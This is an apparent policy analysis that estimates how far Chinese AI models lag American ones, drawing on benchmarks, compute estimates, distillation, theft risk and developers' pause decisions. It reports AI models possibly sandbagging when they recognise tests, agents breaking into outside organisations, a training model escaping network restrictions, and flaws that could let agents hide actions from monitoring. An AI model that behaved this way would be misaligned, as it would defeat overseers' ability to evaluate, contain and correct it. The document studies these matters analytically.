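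A week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary test of K3's cyber skills. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result in such a test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models averaged 20.

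The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete success would not show that a model could break into a well-run company.

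These are small samples. With no successes in 41 tries, K3's true rate on similar flaws could be as high as about 7 percent. One success in ten tries is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. K3's overall cyber rating is also based only on ExploitBench, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than other models. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark earlier that month, so small differences between reports mean little. The gap between 32 and 76 percent is much too large to explain this way.

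Axios may still have been right about coding, because the institutes tested only cyber skills. A developer can match the frontier in web design and still be far behind in hacking. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced hacking requests.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Two other organisations publish regular estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index also uses item response theory, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The British institute estimates the lag for cyber tasks alone in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

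| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro with American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with American models, in five domains | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months, from release dates |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model with best closed model | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
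| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, on cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

DeepSeek's two-month figure and CAISI's eight-month figure are for the same model, so the difference comes from the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, 199 points above V4, which means its odds of solving a task were about three times as high. Training towards public benchmarks could explain DeepSeek's result. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at many laboratories, which buy data for the tests on which they are behind. The scores are real, but a model trained for a test may do less well on unfamiliar work.

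The method of counting months matters almost as much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6. Two American models score slightly lower: GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from December 17, 2025, at 150.9. Matching K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while matching it with Gemini 3 Flash gives four. Counting from the last day on which no closed model scored higher than K2.6 gives five months. That day was in mid-November, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5.

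Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by an average of four months. It counts back to the last day before a closed model pulled ahead, and it allows for error in the scores by treating an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. If Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The gap in points implies a lag of about seven months, since open models averaged 8 points below closed ones and Epoch has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

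Epoch says its four-month estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which the index mostly leaves out, and because closed developers do not always release their best models. Its comparison of open with closed models also only approximates a comparison of China with the United States, since some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open.

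UK AISI measures a narrower skill, cyber, and estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. That is down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag in cyber may really have shortened. CAISI's match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is consistent with that. For general capability in mid-2026, 6 to 8 months seems a better estimate than 2 or 4, because the lower figures depend on tests that developers chose or on a generous rule for what counts as catching up.

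More recent estimates support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published in November 2026, reported that Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind, and that Epoch estimated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware also suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, but an assessment should give this projection less weight than a test result.

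### Objections to CAISI's tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. It also noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, whereas an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. Three tests account for most of V4's poor showing in the CAISI report, and CAISI built two of them. V4 might not have been eight months behind if someone else had chosen the tests.

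CAISI responds that it committed to the whole suite of benchmarks before seeing the results. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but an agency can still choose tasks in advance that favor one country's models, perhaps without meaning to. The commitment also doesn't help much with comparisons over time, since CAISI changed the suite between May and July.

PortBench is the hardest test to defend or attack because outsiders can't see it. CAISI used it in May before publishing a detailed description. Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training on them, but readers have to trust that CAISI wrote fair tasks and marked them correctly. Results on ARC-AGI-2 provide some outside support for the PortBench result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of CAISI, wrote those puzzles and keeps the version used here mostly private. V4 did about as badly on them,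 relative to GPT-5.5, as it did on PortBench. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, so it's unlikely that V4 did badly because CAISI set it up wrongly.

CAISI could release old PortBench tasks after each evaluation, so that critics could check them without compromising the next one. It could also publish the lag with each domain left out in turn. If the lag stayed near eight months both without the cyber tests and without the reasoning test, the complaint about selection would be much weaker.

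Any single score also hides differences between skills. In CAISI's formula, one number, θ, describes a model's ability in mathematics, hacking and everything else. A government worried about cyberattacks would need a different figure for K3 than one worried about commercial competition, and an average of the two figures would mislead both governments. The research institute Ai2 has built a tool called BenchMIRT that separates several abilities within a set of test results.

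### When a score is too low

Small choices by the tester can lower a model's score. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. The prompt only told the model how to lay out its answer and state its confidence. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the computing budget.

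CAISI uses the same agent software and budget for every model, which makes the comparison fairer but may put the scores further from each model's best. A model trained to work with its developer's own software could fall further below its best than one that was not. To find the most a model can do, testers would have to tune the setup for that model and keep raising the budget until the score stopped improving. That takes more time and money than an agency usually has in the week after a release.

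Safeguards can also lower a score. CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, so that refusals would not count as failures. They did not remove the refusals that developers train into the models, although anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. Those refusals probably made little difference in the cyber tests, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

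But the outer filters matter for judging misuse. A criminal who wants to attack a company can download K3 and use all of its capabilities. If he pays for a leading American model instead, he gets it with the filters on. So the gap between the two models may be much smaller for him than it was in the joint test.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stated during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results may not apply to ordinary use. This problem affects tests of safeguards most, because a model may refuse a dangerous request from a tester but comply with the same request from a customer. A capability test could also underestimate a model's abilities if the model had learned to do badly on dangerous tasks when it appeared to be under evaluation.

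Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. The simulated company network, for example, has a deliberate path for the attacker and no defenders, which is rare in real life. Testers can disguise the tasks as ordinary work and see whether the results change, but they can't be sure the disguise has worked. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests helps only if the model writes such thoughts down.

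CAISI's formula offers a partial check for deliberate failure. A model should solve most tasks below its capability level and fail most tasks above it. If it solves hard software problems but fails easy hacking puzzles that need the same skills, testers have a reason to look more closely. This pattern does not prove that the failure is deliberate, since K3's weakness in cyber may reflect its training. A model that deliberately did slightly worse on every task would not show the pattern at all.

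### Tests that fill up

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models when they solve nearly all of it. CAISI's three mathematics tests have reached that point. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on each, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100 percent. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so a single mistake lowers a score by more than three percentage points. On another, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent in CAISI's July results and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0 percent, although Mythos Preview is far stronger on most other tests.

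Saturated benchmarks make a trailing developer look closer to the leader than it is. When two models both answer every question correctly, their scores can't show whether one could solve much harder problems. CAISI can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, as it did by adding ExploitBench, but it then has to run older models on the new benchmark or it can't compare new results with earlier ones.

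METR's time horizon has the same difficulty. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. It fits a curve much like CAISI's, with the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Much of the measure's appeal is that an official can understand "half of all four-hour tasks" more easily than a score of 800. But a model with a four-hour horizon fails half of those tasks, so the measure does not show that it can work reliably for four hours unsupervised.

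In its January 2026 table, METR gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

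To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks in the suite, METR has to extrapolate the curve beyond the data, and one or two lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make because each one takes days of paid work by skilled people. In the January table, the horizon doubled about every three months, and later estimates by others are closer to four. Even at the slower rate, doubling the length of the tasks keeps the suite useful for only about four more months.

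This ceiling makes the leader harder to measure than its followers. If a Chinese model reached 12 hours, METR could still measure it and would know that an American model had reached that level in February 2026. But METR could not tell whether the best American model had by then reached 20 hours or 60, so nobody could use the measure to estimate how long the Chinese developer would need to catch up.

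## Estimating systems that outsiders cannot test

When a developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders have no test scores to work from. They can still estimate how much computing power went into training it, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and then judge what a model trained with that much computing power could do. The estimate of computing power can easily be wrong by a factor of three, sometimes by much more, and the judgment of what the model could do is even less reliable.

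### From chips to operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. If the developer has published the model's design, an analyst can count the operations, which for a language model come to about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a hidden model, the analyst has to work from the hardware:

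training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilisation for large runs.

Consider an illustrative cluster of 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If they run at 35 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

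200,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about five times the threshold in California's law. But an outsider who knows the number of chips still has to guess how many were used, for how long, and at what fraction of their capacity.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cluster | Half | All | All |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 150 days |
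| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The high estimate is nine times the low one, but that assumes all three guesses are wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If their errors are independent, a more realistic ratio is about 3.6. (Its logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the three guesses' high-to-low ratios.)

The share of the cluster is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. He thought a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more, occupying around half the company's chips for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. The illustrative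 cluster would take 165 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, even using every chip.

The other two guesses, utilisation and training duration, have little data behind them. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it studied what drives the growth of training compute. It found that longer runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, so an analyst who assumes last year's duration may underestimate a model's training compute.

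Sometimes the analyst doesn't know the number of chips either and has only a power figure, perhaps from a permit. Epoch AI starts with the 700 watts that an H100 draws, multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, and gets about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The illustrative cluster would then draw about 275 megawatts, and a 500-megawatt site could hold about 360,000 such chips. The estimate changes if the site uses a newer chip that does more work per watt.

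Epoch AI labels its estimates by their margin of error at 90 percent confidence. A "confident" estimate may be off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Estimates for hidden models will usually be speculative too.

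### From operations to capability

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because their methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the central estimate reduces the compute needed by a factor of 8, and the ends of the range reduce it by factors of 3.3 and 28. That spread is almost as large as the ninefold spread from the hardware, and both affect any comparison between a hidden model and a two-year-old one.

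If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a ninefold difference in compute equals about 25 months of improvement in methods. The tests described earlier put Chinese developers about six to eight months behind, so an estimate based on chips alone is too coarse to confirm or refute that lag.

Ranking models by compute can also put them in the wrong order. Transformer reported Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. An analyst who looked only at pretraining compute would have wrongly expected a weaker model. OpenAI had found more efficient ways to improve its models, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and letting the model reason for longer before it replies.

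OpenAI released unusual evidence on this in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is the average

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a 37 percent chance, and 0.76 means 47 percent.

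The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning. Some of the flatness may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that time and has little test data. But the result is consistent with Epoch AI's findings about GPT-5.

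Even a developer's own staff can't tell in advance which abilities will appear at which score on such a graph, according to Pachocki. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI's models began to settle open problems in mathematics after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. An assessor also can't use the scores to compare OpenAI with its rivals. The scores come from a private sample of OpenAI's own code, and no other laboratory's figures were available, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted.

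Using more computing power to run a trained model also adds to its capability. A company can let its own staff run a model for far longer on each problem than any customer would pay for, and outsiders cannot see how much computing power this uses. Chip counts are a poor guide here too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

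### DeepSeek

The best-known test of this kind of reasoning came when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. American export controls were meant to keep Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and many people in Washington inferred that those developers would be well behind. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that DeepSeek had caught American intelligence agencies off guard, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

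The compute formula gave a plausible estimate for DeepSeek's V3. The company's technical report said that the model had 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The report also gave 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which runs at about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, those hours would supply about 10^25 FLOP, so the two figures agree if utilisation was about 33 percent, which is normal. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek told the truth, since the company supplied both figures, but a crude understatement of one would have made them inconsistent.

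The difficulty was in inferring capability from compute. Meta had reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months before V3. According to DeepSeek, V3 matched or beat it on most standard tests with less than a tenth of the compute. At the average rate of progress, five months would reduce the compute needed by about a third. Much of the remaining reduction probably came from V3's design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, whereas Llama uses all of it. Estimates based on average progress are therefore unreliable for a company that has found a better design.

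Chips still mattered, however, and $5.6 million could not buy a frontier laboratory. That widely quoted figure covered only the chip-hours of the final run, priced at $2 each. DeepSeek's report said plainly that it left out earlier research and experiments. Sixteen months after V3, CAISI still estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind. It is also unclear from this case how much of the saving was DeepSeek's own work, because the company may have learned from American models.

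### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. In September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing it to American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the companies extracted billions of tokens, often through middlemen who disguised where the requests came from. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and the $5.6 million figure misleading, because it omits the cost of the data obtained this way.

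The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* summarises the agencies' claim that copying saves Chinese developers computing, electricity and basic research. If they are right, an estimate of a Chinese developer's capabilities based on its chips will be too low, because an American company has already done part of the work. In the article's account, the agencies don't say how large the saving is, which an assessor would need to know to correct the estimate.

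A rough calculation suggests that the saving came after pretraining. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At a generous 5,000 tokens each, that is 80 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of V3's pretraining data. The copied answers therefore can't have replaced pretraining, but they could matter a great deal in the later stages, where a modest number of good worked solutions can teach a model to reason or write software. "Critical core" may be fair for those skills, but it seems too strong for the models as a whole.

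Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026 and K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot probably used the data only in the last stages of K3's training.

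The advisory may not be independent of the American companies either. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same thing earlier in the year. Before counting the agencies as a second source, an assessor should find out how much of their evidence came from the companies' logs.

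Distillation also makes a follower's future harder to predict. A company that depends on it can quickly catch up with released models but will slow down if it loses access to them. The agencies advise American developers to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers or secretly switch them to weaker models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If that works, the Chinese companies could fall further behind even as they acquire more chips. The copies may also be worse than they look. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that they do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

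### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Estimates based on data centres and chip shipments would not reveal the theft.

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a laboratory's model weights and proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. RAND's researchers thought an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 percent chance.

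On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which should keep out criminals but perhaps not a state such as China. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic admitted in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, as saying that neither was fully at level 3.

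These reports concern how well developers protect their models, and they contain no evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model. An assessor still has to allow for theft, preferably in a separate judgement. Suppose she thinks a foreign developer is seven months behind and sees a 5 percent chance that it has stolen the leader's current model. Averaging the two cases gives a lag of 6.65 months, which obscures the case a defence ministry needs to plan for, in which the lag is zero. After a theft, the lag would grow again as the victim trained its next model, unless the thief could use the stolen one to speed up its own research.

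### Models kept in-house

A government needs to know how much stronger a developer's unreleased system is than its released ones, and at which tasks. Knowing only that a stronger system exists is of little use, since developers usually have something newer in-house.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release because of its hacking skills, and gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or cover for a shortage of chips to serve the public. The restriction also made the model harder for Chinese companies to distil. Early accounts of the model came mostly from Anthropic and its partners, as iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики* pointed out in its summary of a Bloomberg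 report. A restricted release may therefore have several motives, and the official reason alone doesn't show how strong the model is.

The mathematics manuscripts were better evidence because outsiders could check them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A correct proof shows that the model can produce one, whatever the company's motives for publishing, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing each success took, or how people chose the problems. The manuscripts therefore establish a minimum for the model's best work in mathematics, but they are very limited evidence of how reliable it is or what it can do in other fields.

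Governments may learn of a hidden capability only because a company tells them. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption, after leading AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that an official declined to name the companies, and that the NSA and two other offices said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* reported that Anthropic had published separate cryptographic research that week with help from unreleased Claude models. Its findings had no practical consequences for current systems. Benchmarks run on public models would not have revealed either discovery.

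The gap may soon grow at Anthropic. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company is also delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research. Outsiders who plot the scores of Anthropic's released models will see them level off. Its internal models may be improving more slowly too, but outsiders can't tell from those scores by how much.

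The same delay also hides more capability when development speeds up. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so holding a model back for three months hides a gain of about 3.5 points. At twice that pace, it would hide about 7. According to Gulf News, METR recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a developer that holds a model back for that long could be ahead of a rival that appears to lead.

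## Judging what developers intend

Anthropic's chief executive announced that delay himself and gave his reasons. An assessor has to decide how much such an announcement reveals about what the company will do next. "Intention" covers several things here, and some are much better evidence of future actions than others.

A stated aim is what a developer's managers say they want. For example, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. A plan adds dates, people and money. Anthropic's delay of its next model is part of a plan, because it comes with a new start date and the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

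In a conditional commitment, a company states what it will do if something happens. For example, if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's safety framework calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards to match (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). Roughly, a model at this level can break into many well-defended systems without human help.

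Other people may be able to overrule the managers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days under pressure from investors and most of the staff. Anyone who had read only the company's legal documents would have expected the board to win. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board now oversees safety decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but it is not publicly known to have overruled Altman. At Meta, the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes, so his wishes matter more than any policy document. Outside shareholders are gaining influence at Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Governments can overrule all of these people.

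### Signals, indices and costs

Political scientists worked out much of the theory of reading intentions while studying rival states. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a company's promise to pause, and a liar can send the same signal as an honest sender. An index is evidence that observers believe is hard to fake because it is tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions. Jervis warned that senders learn which indices observers watch and start to manipulate them.

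Anthropic's transfer of 100 employees is a signal to outsiders, who know about it only because Amodei announced it. Someone who can see which projects those employees work on, such as the METR staff inside the company, can treat the transfer as an index, because a company that cared only about speed would want those people building models.

James Fearon argued in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) that an observer should believe a signal only if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. A government can sink costs by spending money upfront, as when it mobilises troops, or tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it later backs down, as when a leader makes a threat in front of voters.

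A simplified version of the reasoning shows why cost alone isn't enough. Let c be what a pause costs a developer, b what the developer gains if people believe it is cautious, and v the value it places on safety for its own sake. A developer that cares nothing for safety will pause whenever b is greater than c. A cautious one will pause whenever b + v is greater than c. The pause therefore separates the two only if

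b < c < b + v

After a public accident, b is large because regulators and customers are watching. Even a cynical company will then accept a fairly expensive pause, so the pause is weaker evidence of the company's intentions than one might expect from its cost.

Observers also differ in which evidence they notice. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan. She found that political leaders relied on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the other side's leaders, and on evidence that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence services relied more on military arsenals, which they had the staff and expertise to count. The two groups could therefore disagree about an adversary's intentions even when both used real evidence.

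Her cases concern states, but the same split seems likely with AI companies. A minister who has spent an evening with Altman or Amodei will have a view of his sincerity. The minister's technical agency will have test scores and estimates of computing power. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the company would stop, so a standing assessment should list the evidence used for each judgement.

### The case for judging by capability alone

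Some theorists would leave intentions out of assessments altogether. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, which are hard to discern and can change quickly. A new leader can reverse a policy much faster than a state can build an army. A prudent government therefore prepares for what a rival could do.

Anthropic's pause pledge, which it made in September 2023 and removed in February 2026, supports Mearsheimer's side. A government that had relied on the pledge would have lost its protection on the day Anthropic published the new policy.

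But the argument is weaker for AI developers than for armies, because it assumes that capability is easier to observe and slower to change than intention. Estimates of a hidden model's training compute can differ by a factor of nine, and a new model can change a developer's capabilities within months. A government that looked only at capability would also find every leading developer about equally worrying, which wouldn't help it decide where to send a dozen inspectors. Nor could it tell from test scores whether a company would stop.

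A workable compromise is to plan for the worst case based on capabilities, and to use intentions to decide what to watch and how urgently. A state can buy patches and backup systems because a model could attack its power grid, without knowing whether anyone wants to attack the grid. But to decide whether to write a law on pausing AI development, it needs a view of what the companies would do without one.

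### Would a developer stop?

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead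 over a competitor.

In Fearon's terms, the old pledge tied the company's hands, because breaking it would damage Anthropic's reputation. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The damage with investors can't have been severe, given the size of the share sale nine months later. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8.

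In March 2026, an analyst should have expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to accept a short pause to fix a known fault after a serious scare, but neither to accept a long one while competitors carried on. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pledge was the risk of being left behind, which would take longer than a few weeks. OpenAI's rule was still in force, but the analyst should not have concluded from this that only OpenAI might pause.

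In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, the company had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI reported significant costs and delays, and estimated that expanded monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

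The restrictions on Astra didn't last long. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. It declared Astra Critical on September 1 and began rolling the model out to customers two days later. This may be consistent with its framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when it had met the condition.

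Anthropic also paused, although it had dropped its pledge to do so. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It behaved much like the company that had a pause pledge, so the wording of their policies would have been a poor guide to whether either would pause for a short time.

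OpenAI paused training again in September after a model it was training got past its network restrictions, an escape that IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates to September 20. According to the company's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, it set teams of AI agents to attack its repaired research environment, fixed the holes they found, and resumed training on October 1, eleven days after stopping. METR and Redwood Research separately reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

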